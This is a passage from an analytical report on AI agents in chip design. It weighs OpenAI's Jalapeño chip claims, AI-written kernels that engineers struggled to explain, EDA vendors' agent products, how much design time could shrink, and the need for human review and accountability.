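Jalapeño is the most important manufactured example because it is a large commercial chip on an advanced process. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with the chip company Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation. OpenAI said the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its models sped up parts of the work.

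OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the figure leaves out earlier work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time from hiring the first team members to tape-out in November 2025 at about 16 months. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 18 to 24 months that Huxiu says a chip usually takes from the idea. It is still fast for a new team, but the schedule alone can't show how much time the models saved. OpenAI also spent heavily, hired experienced people and had Broadcom's help, and no second team built the same chip without AI.

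OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the models explored different ways to implement circuits, shortened the rounds of design and verification, and helped optimize the arithmetic. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's figures for the area saved, 8% in the vector units and 10% in the matrix engine.

These are substantial savings for parts that engineers usually optimize hard, but they apply only to those parts. Suppose the matrix engine takes up 30% of the chip and the vector units 10%. The whole chip would then shrink by

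```text
0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 8% = 3.8%
```

The comparison is also with the initial version of each block, which a human engineer with more time would have improved too. OpenAI said the new blocks were also faster and used less power, but didn't give the operating conditions.

Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, so the models that worked on its design must have been those of 2025. In August of that year, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at just over two hours. Today's models could probably do more, so Jalapeño isn't a good guide to the limits of AI in chip design.

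People approved the result, and Huxiu reports that the final sign-off used standard electronic design automation (EDA) tools. By June, engineering samples were running AI models at the clock rate and power planned for production.

In August, OpenAI reported that its chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its lab but didn't run the full set. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as OpenAI's chip. The results are for the whole chip, and most of the advantage presumably comes from an architecture that people chose.

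Jalapeño hasn't reached the last level of evidence. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August and planned to start using it by the end of 2026. A second version, expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt, was already at the factory. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come late in 2027, and problems that appear only after long use could be discovered then.

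### The code that engineers couldn't explain

In the summer of 2026, a story spread that OpenAI's engineers no longer understood the code that AI had written for Jalapeño. Antipov (2026), in *Первый шаг к восстанию машин уже сделан*, traces it to a video in which Jordan Nanos, a SemiAnalysis analyst who co-wrote *OpenAI Jalapeño*, described visiting OpenAI's lab. Nanos and colleagues had gone through a file of about 30,000 lines with the engineers, who repeatedly said they couldn't immediately explain what a particular instruction was for.

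The file contained software kernels, not the chip's RTL. The engineers understood the architecture and how the system worked. Nanos called the code "slop" because of how it looked, but the code passed its checks and ran fast.

One of the kernels computed attention for a DeepSeek model. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI had no kernels of this kind before the benchmark, and that Codex wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers. That makes it less surprising that people struggled to explain this low-level code, which they hadn't written, when a visitor pointed at a line.

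There is good evidence that the code works. OpenAI runs correctness checks on each kernel and uses a sanitizer, a tool that looks for errors such as reading the wrong memory. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that models score about as well on a school mathematics test when they run on Jalapeño as when they run on Nvidia chips. That test would expose a badly broken kernel but could miss small numerical errors, which don't always change a model's answers. In some parts of OpenAI's GPT-OSS model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

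This approach is reasonable for kernels because engineers can go back to an older version the same day if one turns out to be wrong. They may still need an agent to find the fault, and the agent may fail. The approach would be much more dangerous for RTL, because a mistake would already be in the masks by the time anyone needed to understand it. Nothing in Nanos's account suggests that OpenAI worked this way on RTL.

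### Agents from the tool vendors

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the world's EDA tools, and all three now offer agents that run them.

| Product | What it automates | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synopsys Autopilot, part of AgentEngineer | Chip development, divided among seven specialized agents | General release planned by the end of 2026 |
| GPT-Synopsys, with OpenAI | Running Synopsys tools, reading their output and revising the design | In development |
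| Cadence ChipStack AI Super Agent | Writing circuits and testbenches, planning tests, debugging | Launched in February 2026 |
| Siemens Questa One Agentic Toolkit | Writing RTL, planning verification, debugging | Early access from February 2026 |

*Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Autopilot's agents work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. Siemens took a similar approach by connecting its verification tools to general coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, so engineers can keep the agent they already use and give it access to commercial simulators.

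Although these agents are marketed as "autonomous", established simulators, timing analyzers and layout checkers evaluate each result, and the customer's engineers decide whether to accept it. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools". This is the same accept-or-reject loop as in HORIZON, but with better tools and a person making the final decision.

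The most ambitious plan is GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes it as a specialized model that will operate EDA tools. Huxiu adds that OpenAI gets licenses to Synopsys tools to develop the model and the two companies will share the revenue. They plan to sell the model, computing power and tool licenses together. The model's specialized training could reduce the mistakes in command arguments seen in PDAGENT-BENCH. Synopsys and OpenAI have begun early technical work with chip companies, but there is no finished product to measure.

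Customers have so far disclosed more about their spending than their savings. In a typical trial, according to Huxiu, fewer than ten engineers with four or five licenses first try the agent on small blocks or old designs. The trial costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the company watches the results for a year to 18 months before deciding whether to expand. Many trials of this year's agents therefore haven't finished.

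ChipAgents, which competes with the three big vendors, says more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its product. Huxiu, citing an industry expert, reports that Analog Devices pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year plus a charge for tokens. That charge is expected to rise from under $5 million to around $20 million. Spending on that scale suggests that Analog Devices finds the product useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the agents found or missed, or whether the chips needed fewer repeats. Two customers, Micron and MediaTek, are also investors in ChipAgents, so their use of the product is weaker evidence than a sale to an outsider.

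### Could a chip take only months?

The case for much faster design is strongest for the early stages. Huxiu cites experts who say that writing RTL and verifying it takes 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. This is also the work that agents do best, since they can run a simulation, read the errors and try again at any hour. Taking 13 months as the middle value, and assuming that the stages follow one another:

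```text
Today:                       13     + 11 = 24 months
RTL and checks 5x faster:    13 / 5 + 11 = 13.6 months
RTL and checks instant:       0     + 11 = 11 months
```

Agents could therefore cut the design time to about a year even if the other stages didn't improve. To cut it to a few months, they would also have to speed up architecture, layout and sign-off. They have started on all three, but the time spent waiting for tools limits them. Huxiu points out that a change that looks better after synthesis isn't necessarily better after layout, and that finding out can take days.

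An agent can't shorten the manufacturing that follows. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and by late August 2026 OpenAI had spent three months testing the physical chips, so fabrication and packaging must have taken around six months. A company that designs a chip in three months would still wait longer than that for the first samples, and would repeat much of the wait if it had to manufacture a corrected version. Faster design can make careful checking more valuable, because a second manufacturing run then takes up a larger share of the schedule.

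Lack of access to proprietary data could also slow agents down. Most real chip designs, and the records of what went wrong with them, belong to the companies that made them. Huxiu argues that even a model developer and an EDA vendor working together lack this information. This shortage matters less for ordinary digital logic, where GPT-5.4 fixed over 70% of real bugs after training that presumably relied mostly on public code. It probably matters more for analog blocks, packaging and manufacturing yield, which have few public examples. OpenAI can now learn from its own chip, and a second generation is well into development. Tool vendors could also restrict what outside agents may do with their software.

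Some of the missing knowledge isn't written down. *What the Architect Owns* gives the example of a packaging engineer who knows that dividing a chip in a certain way will break its power supply. A human designer would ask this colleague, while an agent working from files may produce a design that meets every stated rule but doesn't work. An agent can also ask questions, as Hickey's did before work began, but it has to know whom to ask and what to ask about.

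### Review and responsibility

Krishna and colleagues at Verkor found that human review became the main bottleneck once Design Conductor could do the engineering. Agents can write code faster than engineers can review it. Hickey's agents, for example, wrote 22,679 lines of Verilog during a seven-day project. An engineer reviewing 150 lines an hour would need about 150 hours to read them, or nearly four working weeks, and a reviewer in a hurry is likely to miss things.

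Other agents can do some of the reviewing, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the OpenTitan experiment. But someone still has to decide which warnings are real, and that experiment produced many false alarms.

Hickey tried to remove the need for code review by having a computer check proofs, but this saved less time than one might expect. Over roughly the last five days, which Hickey recorded in detail, the project took 37 hours of human attention, or nearly eight hours a day. This count is generous because it includes breaks of up to 20 minutes. Hickey spent the time supervising the agents, deciding what to build, and checking that the theorems stated what was intended. Hickey also reserved every irreversible step, such as submitting the chip or buying something, which the agents prepared but did not carry out. Hickey took seven of these steps and chose not to take five others.

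*What the Architect Owns* argues that this kind of authority has to stay with people, because a model can't answer for the consequences of a bad chip. For each design, a company should be able to name who set the goal, who trusted the evidence and who could have rejected the result. It also warns that the power to reject is useless if it comes too late. In its example from cancer research, two outside statisticians showed that a method for choosing chemotherapy was worthless, but 117 patients had joined trials based on it by the time anyone listened.

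This argument holds even if no engineer reads every line. Engineers already approve chips with millions of gates that no one has inspected individually, because they trust the synthesis and checking tools. They could come to trust agents in a similar way, but their trust in those tools developed over decades of manufacturing chips. For now, a company can save review time more safely by giving agents blocks that have an exact reference model, such as arithmetic units, and keeping its engineers for the interfaces, the specification and the decision to tape out.
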